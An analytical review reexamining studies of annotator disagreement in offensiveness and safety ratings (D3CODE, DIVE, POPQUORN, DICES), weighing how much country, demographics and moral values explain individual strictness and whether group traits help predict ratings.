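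In the D3CODE regression, differences between individuals account for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9 percent and region for 0.7 percent. Country and region together account for about 8 percent of the differences in strictness between annotators. These figures imply that two people from the same country typically differ in strictness by about 0.9 points on the rating scale. The gap between the strictest and most lenient regions is only 0.39 points.

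Widening the pool to 21 countries therefore didn't make group membership a major source of differences in strictness. Country and region account for 3.6 percent of total variance, which is, if anything, less than the rough estimate of 5 to 10 percent for race in DICES. The comparison is loose because the two datasets use different scales and items. Both figures also leave out group-by-item interactions.

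### Do moral values explain more than country?

After rating the comments, participants answered a 36-statement questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which also inspired the test of hidden traits in Scruples. Each person gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of six moral concerns. The last column below, calculated from the published test statistics, shows the share of the variation in each score that lies between regions.

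| Foundation | Concern | Variation between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others | 5% |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | 2% |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match people's contributions | 8% |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | 14% |
| Loyalty | Cooperation within one's own group | 21% |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | 25% |

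Davani and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether these values could explain the regional differences. To explain them, a value must differ between regions and also predict ratings when region is held constant. Only Care and Purity had a significant mediating effect. Loyalty and Authority vary greatly between regions, so their lack of an effect suggests that they have little to do with how offensive people find these comments.

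In most regions, people with higher Care and Purity scores gave higher ratings. This relationship was strongest in the Arab region and was reversed in the Sinosphere. The researchers attribute the reversal to the unusual data from China.

They then split each person's score into their country's average and their deviation from it. People one point above their national average on Care rated comments 0.14 points higher, and those one point above it on Purity rated them 0.05 points higher. Both effects were significant, while the effects of the national averages were not. Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more than national ones. However, the coefficient for a country's average Care score was 0.27, larger than the individual one, and for Purity the two coefficients were equal. With only 21 countries, even a large national effect could easily miss significance.

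D3CODE also concludes that moral values play a "far more important role" than geo-cultural differences, but this doesn't follow from the variance figures. The 39.5 percent for individuals includes every lasting difference in strictness between people in the same country, whatever its cause. Suppose Care scores within a country had a standard deviation of one point, which would be wide for a five-point scale where most people score high. A coefficient of 0.14 would then account for only about 1 percent of the variance in ratings, less than country does. The questionnaire measures values imperfectly, so the true share may be higher, but most of the differences between individuals remain unexplained.

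Even the effect of Care may come partly from how people use rating scales. People who tend to choose high numbers on any scale will score higher on Care and also rate comments as more offensive. This habit can't explain the whole effect, because it would raise all six scores, and four of them had no significant mediating effect.

### DIVE: 1,000 images and 30 groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, took DIVE's images from a public challenge in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that made an image generator produce something harmful. They chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs: 450 for bias, 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence. Each pair already had six judgments, one from the person who submitted it and five from raters trained in safety policy. The researchers prioritized pairs whose six judgments were most evenly split, so DIVE probably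 contains more disagreement than an ordinary set of images would.

DIVE recruited 23 to 25 people for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. The main analysis uses 31,980 responses, or about 32 per prompt-image pair, from the same 637 annotators whose comments Wang, Díaz and colleagues analyzed. The table gives the annotators' average ratings of harm to themselves and to others, from 0 (harmless) to 4, and the group association index (agreement within a group divided by agreement with everyone else). The agreement figures use the higher of each person's two ratings.

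| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
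| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

(The averages are about a tenth higher than those in Wang, Díaz and colleagues' analysis, apparently because the lower figures include the harmless images used as an attention check.)

The significance tests in DIVE treat each person's 50 or so ratings as independent, but the largest gaps would probably still be significant under a stricter test. With about 127 people in each group, chance would produce a Black–White gap of at least 0.43 less than one time in 1,000, even if annotators' personal averages had a standard deviation of one point. The gap is still modest when individual ratings are compared. The probability that a Black annotator rated harm to self higher than a White annotator did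 was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. In DICES, however, younger people were noticeably stricter.

Agreement varies even less than average ratings do. Overall agreement was 0.24, and every group in the table is close to that. Black annotators agreed significantly less with others than random groups of annotators did, which is better evidence of a distinct viewpoint than there is for most groups in DICES. The ethnic categories are also broad. Because of the recruiting platform's options, the researchers counted Southeast Asians as South Asian and people from the Middle East as East Asian, which could lower agreement within those groups.

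Rastogi and colleagues argue that narrower groups are more cohesive than broad ones. Their best examples are Black annotators aged 18 to 27, with an index of 1.38, and those aged 28 to 43, with 1.29. But the average index for the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity is 1.05, hardly more than the 1.04 for the five ethnic groups. Narrower groups vary more in both directions, as small samples tend to, and the oldest East Asian and Latinx annotators both have an index of 0.83. Only the results for Black annotators as a whole and for the two younger Black groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The finding therefore applies mainly to younger Black annotators rather than to narrow groups in general.

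### General strictness or particular kinds of harm

The differences between D3CODE's regional averages look like differences in strictness. Because every region rated every comment, the researchers could also look for group-by-item interactions, where regional differences change from comment to comment. About four people per region rated each comment, which is too few for a reliable regional comparison on any single comment, but a multilevel model could still estimate how much regional differences vary across all 4,554 comments.

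Rastogi and colleagues used a simulation to compare the three types of harm in DIVE. For each pair, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They counted the pairs that the group called unsafe and the others called safe in at least half of the draws. Women flagged 9 to 14 pairs of each type that men passed, which fits with women being stricter in general. South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias pairs that others passed. White annotators passed 17 bias pairs that others flagged.

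The ethnic differences thus seem to depend partly on content, although South Asian annotators also flagged additional violent and explicit pairs, and Black annotators flagged additional violent ones. The 100 repeated draws are weaker evidence than they appear, because each pair has only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so draws of five mostly reuse the same people. Random groups of the same size would also flag some pairs that other groups passed, and the researchers don't report how often that would happen.

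They also found that the trained raters often rated bias pairs as safe when the new annotators considered them harmful. This seems to reverse the pattern in DICES, where experts were stricter than annotators, but much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. When two pairs were equally split, they favored the one that the submitter had called unsafe and most trained raters had called safe. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, no trained rater had said "unsafe".

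### Definitions, language, scales and unfamiliar references

Ratings may differ between countries because people understand the word "offensive" differently, rather than because their values differ. Davani and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants a definition that mentioned profanity, rudeness and the intention to insult. Regional differences were slightly smaller in this half, with a test statistic of 15.2 instead of 19.0, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. Large regional differences remained even with the definition, so the lack of a shared definition can't be the main cause.

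Second-language readers may miss an insult or misjudge the force of a swearword. The attention check doesn't rule this out, since its five comments were easy to understand. But the ratings don't divide simply between native speakers and others. The Sinosphere's average matches Oceania's, and Western Europe, which includes Germany and the Netherlands, doesn't differ significantly from North America.

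Confusion could still raise a region's average, because most ratings are near the bottom of the scale and a random answer averages 2. About a third of the Arab region's answers would have to be random to explain its whole gap with Oceania. That seems too many for people who passed the check, though a smaller share could explain part of the gap. Requiring good English may hide national differences, if fluent English speakers in Egypt or Brazil think more like Americans than their compatriots do.

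People in some cultures may also be more willing to choose the extremes of a rating scale. A yes-or-no question removes this possibility. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether 1,580 posts were hateful. Five people per country judged each post, and their majority answer became the country's label. Pairs of countries gave the same label to 78.8 percent of posts on average. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain (83.7 percent) and lowest between Singapore and South Africa (74.0 percent).

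Most of this disagreement would arise between any two panels of five people. Lee and colleagues formed random panels from all the answers and found that pairs of countries agreed less than pairs of random panels by 2.58 standard deviations, which is at most about 2.5 percentage points with 1,580 posts. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, since Singapore's labels differed most and only its annotators came from a particular platform. Even when the question is yes-or-no, people can have different thresholds for calling a post "hateful".

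Unfamiliar references can explain why panels disagree about a post. In one joke, the trees in Harlem are there to provide free public transit. Its racism is hard to see without knowing that Harlem is a historically Black neighborhood in New York. The South African panel judged the joke not hateful, while the other four judged it hateful. Local knowledge doesn't explain every disagreement. The Australian panel judged a post containing "pikey," a British slur for Travellers, not hateful, but the American, Singaporean and South African panels agreed with the British panel that it was hateful. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to sarcasm and to annotators' personal views on divisive topics.

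A reader who misses a reference in a comment will usually see nothing wrong with it. This might help explain the low ratings from China in D3CODE, but not why people in Latin America and the Arab region gave higher ratings than North Americans. DIVE's annotators could answer "unsure" and say that they lacked the cultural context. Offering the same option in a study of many countries would help distinguish people who find a comment harmless from people who don't understand it.

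## POPQUORN: demographic effects that weaken on reanalysis

An effect of race or age on ratings can be statistically significant or not depending on whether the regression gives each annotator a baseline. Researchers have analyzed POPQUORN both ways. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, gave baselines only to the items and found significant effects of race and age on how offensive people find Reddit comments. Maurer and colleagues added a baseline for each annotator, and every significant effect in their table of results lost its significance, although the estimates hardly changed.

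### Offensiveness ratings from 262 people

POPQUORN covers four tasks: rating how offensive comments are, answering questions about a passage, rewriting emails to make them more polite, and rating the politeness of emails. It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited through Prolific in samples that matched the US population in sex, age and race.

For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). Each person rated about 50 comments, for a total of 13,036 ratings, or 8.7 per comment. The comments came from Ruddit, an older dataset that already included offensiveness scores. Pei and Jurgens expected raters' backgrounds to matter most for borderline comments, so they favored those over comments with extreme scores. Agreement was fairly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29.

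In Pei and Jurgens's regression, compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher, white annotators 0.10 points lower, and Hispanic annotators 0.41 points lower. People over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, perhaps because they were less used to how people write on Reddit. Non-binary annotators gave lower ratings than men. Ratings did not differ significantly between women and men or across education levels, although the difference for graduates of advanced programs was close to significant. Pei and Jurgens concluded that in subjective tasks such differences are "not mistakes but rather valid differences in views," which is the empirical form of the perspectivist claim.

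They also compared each racial group's average ratings with the original Ruddit scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they inferred that white people had probably supplied most of the original labels. But most of the gap could come from the number of ratings in each average. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) counts 197 white and 65 non-white annotators in this part of POPQUORN, which works out to between six and seven white ratings per comment and about two from all other groups together. An average of six or seven ratings is much more stable than a single rating. If everyone had the same views and the white average had a correlation of 0.66 with the Ruddit score, the expected correlation would be about 0.42 for a single rating and 0.52 for an average of two.

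### The same estimates with larger standard errors

Maurer and colleagues first repeated the original regression, with some different comparison groups, and then added the annotator baselines. Judging from the estimates, their version compares each age group with people over 65 and each level of education with a college degree. This is why a graduate degree has a significant effect in their repetition but not in the original, which compared it with high school. The table shows some of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and an estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

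| Group | Compared with | Comment baselines only | Comment and annotator baselines | p-value with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
| White | Asian | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) | 0.46 |
| Women | Men | −0.021 (0.020) | −0.015 (0.072) | 0.84 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |
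| Aged 25–29 | Over 65 | −0.300 (0.045) | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 | Over 65 | 0.196 (0.051) | 0.190 (0.180) | 0.29 |
| Graduate degree | College degree | 0.066 (0.027) | 0.067 (0.095) | 0.48 |

With comment baselines only, 14 of the 16 demographic differences were significant. With both sets of baselines, none was.

The estimates stay almost the same because everyone rated about the same number of comments, so each person has about the same influence on a group's average in both models. The standard errors grow because the model no longer treats one person's 50 ratings as independent.

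### How similar one person's ratings are

The increase in the standard errors makes it possible to work out how consistently strict or lenient people were. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole hospitals to a treatment, because patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give the usual approximation for how much larger the standard error should be. Applied to annotators, it is:

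> factor = √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of ratings per person, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person after accounting for differences between comments. The standard error for women rose from 0.0203 to 0.0723, a factor of 3.56, which is 12.7 when squared. With 49.8 ratings per person, *ρ* is (12.7 − 1) / 48.8, or about 0.24. Maurer and colleagues do not report this figure, but it can be calculated from the published table. Every row gives nearly the same *ρ*, since the factor is always between 3.55 and 3.58.

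A correlation of 0.24 means that strictness accounts for about 24 percent of the variance left after removing differences between comments. If the alpha of 0.29 fairly estimates the comments' share of the total variance, comments account for about 29 percent of it, strictness for about 17 percent, and everything else for about 54 percent.

The standard errors also imply that two randomly chosen annotators differ in strictness by about 0.6 points on average, three times the estimated gap between Black and Asian annotators. This is clear evidence of stable differences between people, although some of the variation may reflect how they use a five-point scale.

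For comparing groups, each person's 50 ratings therefore give only about as much information as four independent ratings, and the whole dataset about as much as 1,030. Having the same people rate an unlimited number of comments would reduce the standard error for women only from 0.072 to 0.070. Halving it would take about four times as many people.

### Too few people in most groups

A difference that is no longer statistically significant may still be real. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between women and men runs from −0.16 to 0.13 points, which rules out a large average difference. For Black and Asian annotators, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.50, so Black annotators might be anywhere from slightly more lenient than Asian annotators to half a point stricter. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half of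 the time.

The main problem is that the groups are small. The standard errors imply roughly 37 Black, 21 Asian and six Hispanic annotators, which fits the count of 65 non-white people. The largest estimate in the table, for Hispanic annotators, depends on about six people.

Asian annotators are also a poor comparison group because there were so few of them. The table doesn't directly test the difference between Black and white annotators, who are more numerous. That difference is 0.29 points in both models, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.10 in the model with annotator baselines. The p-value would be around 0.006, or about 0.04 after correction for the six possible pairs of racial groups. So the difference between Black and white annotators may remain after the reanalysis. This is the difference that matters most to Pei and Jurgens, who warn that systems trained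 on white annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive comments are to Black people.

The results for age are also unsettled. The ten age bands average 26 people each. In each of the three bands covering ages 25 to 39, people gave ratings 0.26 to 0.30 points lower than people over 65 did, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.08. Merging these three bands would probably produce a significant difference, but the p-value would be hard to trust because the merger would have been chosen after seeing the results. A single test of whether the ten bands differ at all would be better.

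### Four datasets and more than 300 text features

Maurer and colleagues repeated the original regression in an appendix to a much larger study of which annotators differ over which kinds of text. They analyzed POPQUORN, D3CODE, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected, always with baselines for both comments and annotators.

The researchers started with 327 features of each comment, such as its length, its number of slurs, the emotions associated with its words and how often it names a person. They grouped strongly correlated features and kept one from each group, which left 113 for POPQUORN. Each model included the text features, the annotators' traits, pairs of traits, and combinations of a trait with a text feature.

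To limit chance findings among so many effects, the researchers used a horseshoe prior, which is an initial assumption that most effects are close to zero and a few may be large. It pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly toward zero and changes large, well-supported ones little. The researchers counted an effect as surviving if its 90 percent credible interval still excluded zero.

| Dataset | Effects in the model | Surviving annotator characteristics | Surviving text features | Surviving interactions |
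|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 455 | None | 5 | 2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 677 | None | 11 | 4 |
| D3CODE, two halves | 816 | Care, in both halves | None | Many |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments, at least two of three subsets | 1,652 | Two opinions about the particular comment | None | 6 |

In POPQUORN, comments with more hateful or negative words got higher ratings. Comments with words for moral failings, such as "evil" or "immoral," got lower ratings, apparently because people use these words more to argue about ethics than to insult anyone. Older annotators' ratings depended more on the number of hateful words than younger annotators' did. Women and men also responded differently to comments that name people.

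In the hate speech corpus, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. Another interaction, between being Hindu and the number of words the software couldn't classify, was an accident of who rated which comments, as Maurer and colleagues point out. Comments with many misspellings or non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Such accidents are hard to avoid with only about four annotators per comment.

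### Text features that predict disagreement

Most of the surviving predictors in POPQUORN and the hate speech corpus are text features, but they predict how high a comment's ratings are, not how much people disagree about it. Testing whether certain texts divide people requires predicting the variation in each comment's ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, did this for the hate speech corpus, Kumar and colleagues' toxicity corpus, and a corpus of offensive posts. They trained small neural networks on the text alone and tested them on new comments. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.45 for hate speech, 0.39 for offensive posts and 0.31 for toxicity.

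These correlations are moderate, and they may both understate and overstate the role of the text. The variance of four or five ratings is a rough measure of how much people in general disagree, so even a perfect predictor would fall well short of 1. But a comment that nearly everyone rates at the bottom of the scale can't have much variance, so a network could predict some of the variance just by recognizing harmless comments. The networks were also no better than a rule that always answers "yes" at predicting whether a toxicity comment would cause any disagreement. Both get an F1 score of 0.92.

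Zhang and Çöltekin also tried to separate comments that produce two opposing camps from those that merely produce a spread of answers. For this they propose an opposition index:

> index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

The low and high shares are the proportions of annotators who chose the low and high ends of the scale. One post was a joke that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three annotators called it offensive and three did not, so its index is 1, the maximum. If all six had answered "maybe," the index would be 0. The networks usually underestimated the index of the most divided comments. Predictions from a moderately accurate system tend to fall closer to the average than the true values do, so the underestimates don't necessarily mean that opposing camps are especially hard to predict. With only six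 annotators, an even split may also be partly due to chance.

### Strict about traits and lenient about interactions

Maurer and colleagues call their method conservative, and for annotators' traits it is. The horseshoe prior can shrink a real effect to almost nothing if the effect is small or the data are sparse, and POPQUORN has very little data on most groups. Their main analysis compared Black annotators directly with white annotators, and the difference did not remain. But the prior could easily have removed a true gap of 0.29 points estimated from fewer than 40 Black annotators.

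The method may not be conservative enough for interactions between a trait and a text feature, because the models have no random slopes, which would let each annotator react to a feature by a different amount. Some people are very sensitive to swearwords, for example, and others hardly notice them. If several of the most sensitive people in POPQUORN happen to be over 60, a model without random slopes treats each of their ratings as separate evidence that older people react more strongly to swearing. The annotator baselines were meant to correct this mistake for general strictness, but they don't correct it for sensitivity to a feature.

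Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, measured how often leaving out random slopes produces false positives. Barr simulated thousands of experiments, each with 24 people in two groups that did not differ in how they reacted to a change in conditions. A sound test should produce a false positive in about 5 percent of them. Models with a baseline for each person but no random slopes produced false positives in 17 percent when each person gave four answers per condition, 27 percent with eight and 40 percent with 16. Adding the random slope lowered the rate to about 6 percent.

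These percentages don't carry over directly, because Barr's simulated people differed a good deal in sensitivity and Barr used ordinary significance tests, not a horseshoe prior. But the error grows with the number of answers per person, and POPQUORN has 50 per person. Maurer and colleagues explain that they didn't have the computing resources for random slopes and that theory gave them no strong reason to include any. Each model already took four to 12 days to run.

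The absence of random slopes matters for their main conclusion that combinations of people and texts are more important than either alone. In POPQUORN, their model in effect tests a trait against the differences among 262 people, but tests a combination of trait and text against the scatter of 13,036 ratings. Combinations of trait and text would therefore pass the test more easily even if they were no more common or important than effects of traits. The combination of age and politics in the hate speech corpus doesn't have this problem, because both are traits of the annotator and the baselines already allow for differences between people.

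### Two halves of D3CODE

Repeating an analysis with different annotators is a good check on such flukes. D3CODE is large enough for this, so Maurer and colleagues randomly split its 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar demographic profiles and fitted the same model to each. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves.

Of the traits, only Care, the moral concern with protecting others from harm, survived in both halves. This result agrees with the original D3CODE study and makes it unlikely that the effect depends on a few unusual people. No text feature survived alone in either half. About 40 percent of the surviving effects combined a trait with certain kinds of words, and one of these suggests that women give higher ratings than men to comments with slurs about prostitution. Others did not recur. For example, annotators in Egypt responded differently to abusive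 words in the first half but not in the second.

Maurer and colleagues take the effects that did not recur as a sign of variation within groups, but they may also be real effects that one half of the data was too small to detect. Suppose every effect is real and has an independent two-in-three chance of surviving in each half of the data. Of the effects that survive at least once, half would survive in both. We therefore can't infer from a recurrence rate of one half how many of the effects that did not recur are flukes.

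The effects that appeared in both halves are more convincing, because a chance effect of which people were in one half would seldom appear in the other. But both halves rated the same comments, so a chance effect of which comments were chosen could easily appear in both. If people in Egypt objected to a few comments for religious reasons, and those comments happened to be long, both halves would seem to show that Egyptians react to length, which is one of the reported interactions. Ruling this out would require new comments as well as new people.

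### Does "this should be removed" explain a rating?

Maurer and colleagues fitted separate models to three random subsets of the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected. The subsets had different comments and different annotators, and together made up about 16 percent of the data. Only two characteristics were associated with toxicity ratings in all three subsets. People gave lower ratings to comments they were fine with seeing, and higher ratings to comments they thought a site should remove.

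Maurer and colleagues count these opinions as annotator characteristics, but each is one person's view of one comment. In the questionnaire used by Kumar and colleagues, participants first rated how toxic they personally found a comment, and those who found it at all toxic gave their reasons. With the comment still on the screen, everyone was then asked whether they would want to see this type of comment and whether it should be allowed online. Someone who has just called a comment extremely toxic will probably say that it should not be allowed, so that answer does little to explain the rating.

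However, the questions differ. Participants did not want to see 37 percent of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. Of the comments they didn't want to see, they thought only 70 percent should be banned for everyone. Thirty percent of participants never wanted any comment removed, and a tenth of those had rated at least one comment extremely toxic. Answers about removal therefore also reflect people's views on free speech.

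Even so, it can't show where disagreement comes from, because it already reflects the comment's general offensiveness, the annotator's strictness and their particular reaction to that comment. Since the answers come moments apart, it may also reflect a passing mood or a misreading, which no lasting trait could explain.

Including these opinions in the model also changes what we can conclude from it about other traits. In the original analysis by Kumar and colleagues, which had 17,280 participants, the estimate for people who considered religion very important was about 30 times its standard error. Participants gave about 31 ratings each. If each participant's ratings were as similar to one another as those in POPQUORN, accounting for this grouping would make the standard error at most 2.9 times as large, and the estimate would still be about ten times its standard error.

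Yet the importance of religion did not remain a separate effect in all three subsets. One reason may be that each subset has only about 5 percent of the comments. Another is that the model compares people who gave the same answers about seeing and removing a comment. If religious people find more comments objectionable, they will call more of them toxic and also want more of them removed. Holding the answers about removal constant then takes away much of the difference in toxicity ratings. The result is therefore compatible with religion having a large effect on how people react to comments.

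A fairer test would measure the attitude separately from the rating. Researchers could ask people about removing different comments, preferably on another day, and use those answers to predict the toxicity ratings. This would test whether people's general views on moderation explain their ratings, without counting their reactions to the rated comments as an explanation.

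## Can an annotator's group predict the annotator's answers?

The regressions on POPQUORN test whether groups differ on average. Prediction is a more demanding test. If groups drive disagreement, an annotator's answers should be easier to predict from the item and the annotator's race, age or politics than from the item alone.

The result depends on which answers researchers hold back for testing. If the test uses new comments but the same annotators as the training data, a system can do well by learning each person's habits, and knowing their group may not improve its predictions. Only a test on annotators absent from the training data can show that the system has learned something about groups. Many of the conflicting results come from this difference in testing.

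### What share of the disagreement is there to predict?

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted a regression to each of ten sets of ratings. Each regression had a baseline for every text and terms for the available information about annotators, which was usually basic demographics but sometimes also included attitudes or habits. This information explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance in the ratings.

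These are shares of all the variance, including the items' share, which reflects consensus. The share of the disagreement is therefore larger:

> share of disagreement = personal variables' share / (1 − items' share)

Suppose items account for 40 percent of the variance and personal variables for 5 percent. The disagreement is the remaining 60 percent, and personal variables account for 5/60 of it, or about 8 percent. The last column below applies this calculation to Hu and Collier's results.

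| Ratings | Items' share of all variance | Personal variables' share of all variance | Personal variables' share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, acceptability of actions | 33.5% | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | 24.3% | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus, offensiveness | 72.7% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Irony in online posts, five countries | 19.8% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
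| Sap and colleagues, toxicity | 56.6% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 29.3% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 29.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity, volunteers in 87 countries | 41.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 44.0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Acceptability of actions, volunteers in 87 countries | 50.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The correction matters most where items differ greatly. Personal variables account for almost the same share of total variance in the Social Bias Inference Corpus and in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but their share of the disagreement is nearly three times as large in the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

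Even 14 percent may be a substantial part of what any lasting trait could explain. When Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran asked people to label hateful texts twice, lasting differences between people could account for only 29 percent of the disagreement. If the same were true of the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected, the recorded variables would explain about half of those lasting differences. But the 29 percent comes from 22 people doing a different task, so this is only a rough guide.

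Some of the percentages are also too high. POPQUORN has 262 annotators for the offensiveness task, and the regression that Maurer and colleagues repeated has 16 demographic contrasts. Even with the demographic profiles shuffled among the annotators, 16 contrasts would explain about 6 percent of the differences between people by chance. This is about 1 percent of all variance, a third of the 2.9 percent in the table.

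Chance may matter even more for Social Chemistry 101. About a third of the answers that Hu and Collier analyzed seem to come from 100 people, who each gave about 200 answers on the 400 heavily annotated rules. The regression has no separate baseline for each annotator, so these people's individual habits may be counted as effects of their personal variables. The volunteers in 87 countries answered the same kind of question, but their personal variables explained only a twentieth as much of the variation. That figure may be too low, because many volunteers left out information about themselves.

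In Hu and Collier's regressions, a trait has the same effect on every text, so they miss group-by-item interactions. Wang and colleagues compared offensiveness ratings within each item, which should capture these interactions. They found that a single demographic category accounted for at most 6.2 percent of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN and 1.7 percent in DICES. They also found that two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent.

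For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. Personal variables, which included attitudes as well as demographics, explained 71.9 percent of the variance in votes for president. Some political attitudes are nearly the same thing as a vote, but the method can still find strong personal effects where they exist.

Hu and Collier also asked language models from 2023 to predict answers with and without a description of the annotator. Those models' accuracy is now outdated, but the comparison between the survey and the annotation tasks is still useful. Across 21 questions from the election survey, a good model recovered about 81 percent of the variance that a regression could explain. Descriptions of annotators improved predictions much less, and less consistently, for toxicity, irony and politeness. The same models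 could use personal information when it was informative, so the weak results for annotation probably reflect how little the descriptions predict annotators' answers, as well as the models' limits.

### The ecological fallacy

A group average can be a poor guide to an individual. Inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Even if white annotators are more likely to call African American English toxic, a particular white annotator may not.

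A real difference between groups may not help predict individuals' answers. Suppose equal numbers of women and men rate a comment, and 60 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men would call it toxic. Guessing "toxic" for everyone is right 55 percent of the time. Knowing each annotator's gender doesn't improve on this, because "toxic" is still the best guess for women and is as good as "not toxic" for men. Gender would improve accuracy only if most of one group would call the comment toxic and most of the other would not. So if knowing annotators' groups doesn't improve predictions, that is weak evidence that the groups have the same average.

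In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing annotators' groups helps predict their ratings. They used a sample of the toxicity data that Kumar and colleagues collected, in which 5,002 people gave 111,780 ratings of 22,360 comments. Their basic system had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained only on that person's ratings. A second version added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, between the shared part and the personal layers. A third had the same added layers but assigned people to groups at random, because extra layers can improve a system even when the groups mean nothing.

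The three versions performed almost identically. For women, the F1 scores were 62.2 with no group layer, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant.

This shows that four demographic traits add little once a system has about 20 ratings from the same person. The traits could still help predict the answers of someone whose ratings the system hasn't seen. The personal layers could already have learned any strictness that an annotator shared with a group, as the annotator baselines did in Homan and colleagues' models of DICES. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group information is less likely to help when individual answers are available. They tested each trait separately and left out religion, which had the largest effect in the original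 survey.

### Learning about a group or recognizing a person

The 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues), tested how well a language model could predict ratings by annotators who were not in its training data. It combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, DICES-350, and ratings of the intimacy and sentiment of tweets. The researchers trained four versions of Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings. One used the text alone, one added the annotator's age, gender, race and education, one added an identification number for the annotator instead, and one used all of this information.

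When the test used new texts but annotators already seen in training, demographic information improved predictions on all five tasks. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For annotators not seen in training, neither demographics nor ID numbers improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone.

The model had probably used demographics to recognize individuals. In DICES-350, for example, five racial categories, two genders, three age groups and just two levels of education would make 60 possible profiles for 104 people. Many people have a profile that no one else shares, so it identifies them. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing annotators who had unique profiles with annotators who had common ones. The gains were largest for unique profiles, with no consistent gain for common ones.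 If the model had learned how women or older people rate texts, its predictions should also have improved for people with common profiles.

The result for new annotators is limited because POPQUORN's offensiveness task has very few Asian and Hispanic annotators, and the researchers must hold some of them back for the test. A model can't learn much about a group from the few who remain. The datasets also share no measure of politics, religion or attitudes. The study is strong evidence against using four standard demographic traits to predict an individual's opinions, but it leaves open whether a larger study or better questions could improve the predictions.

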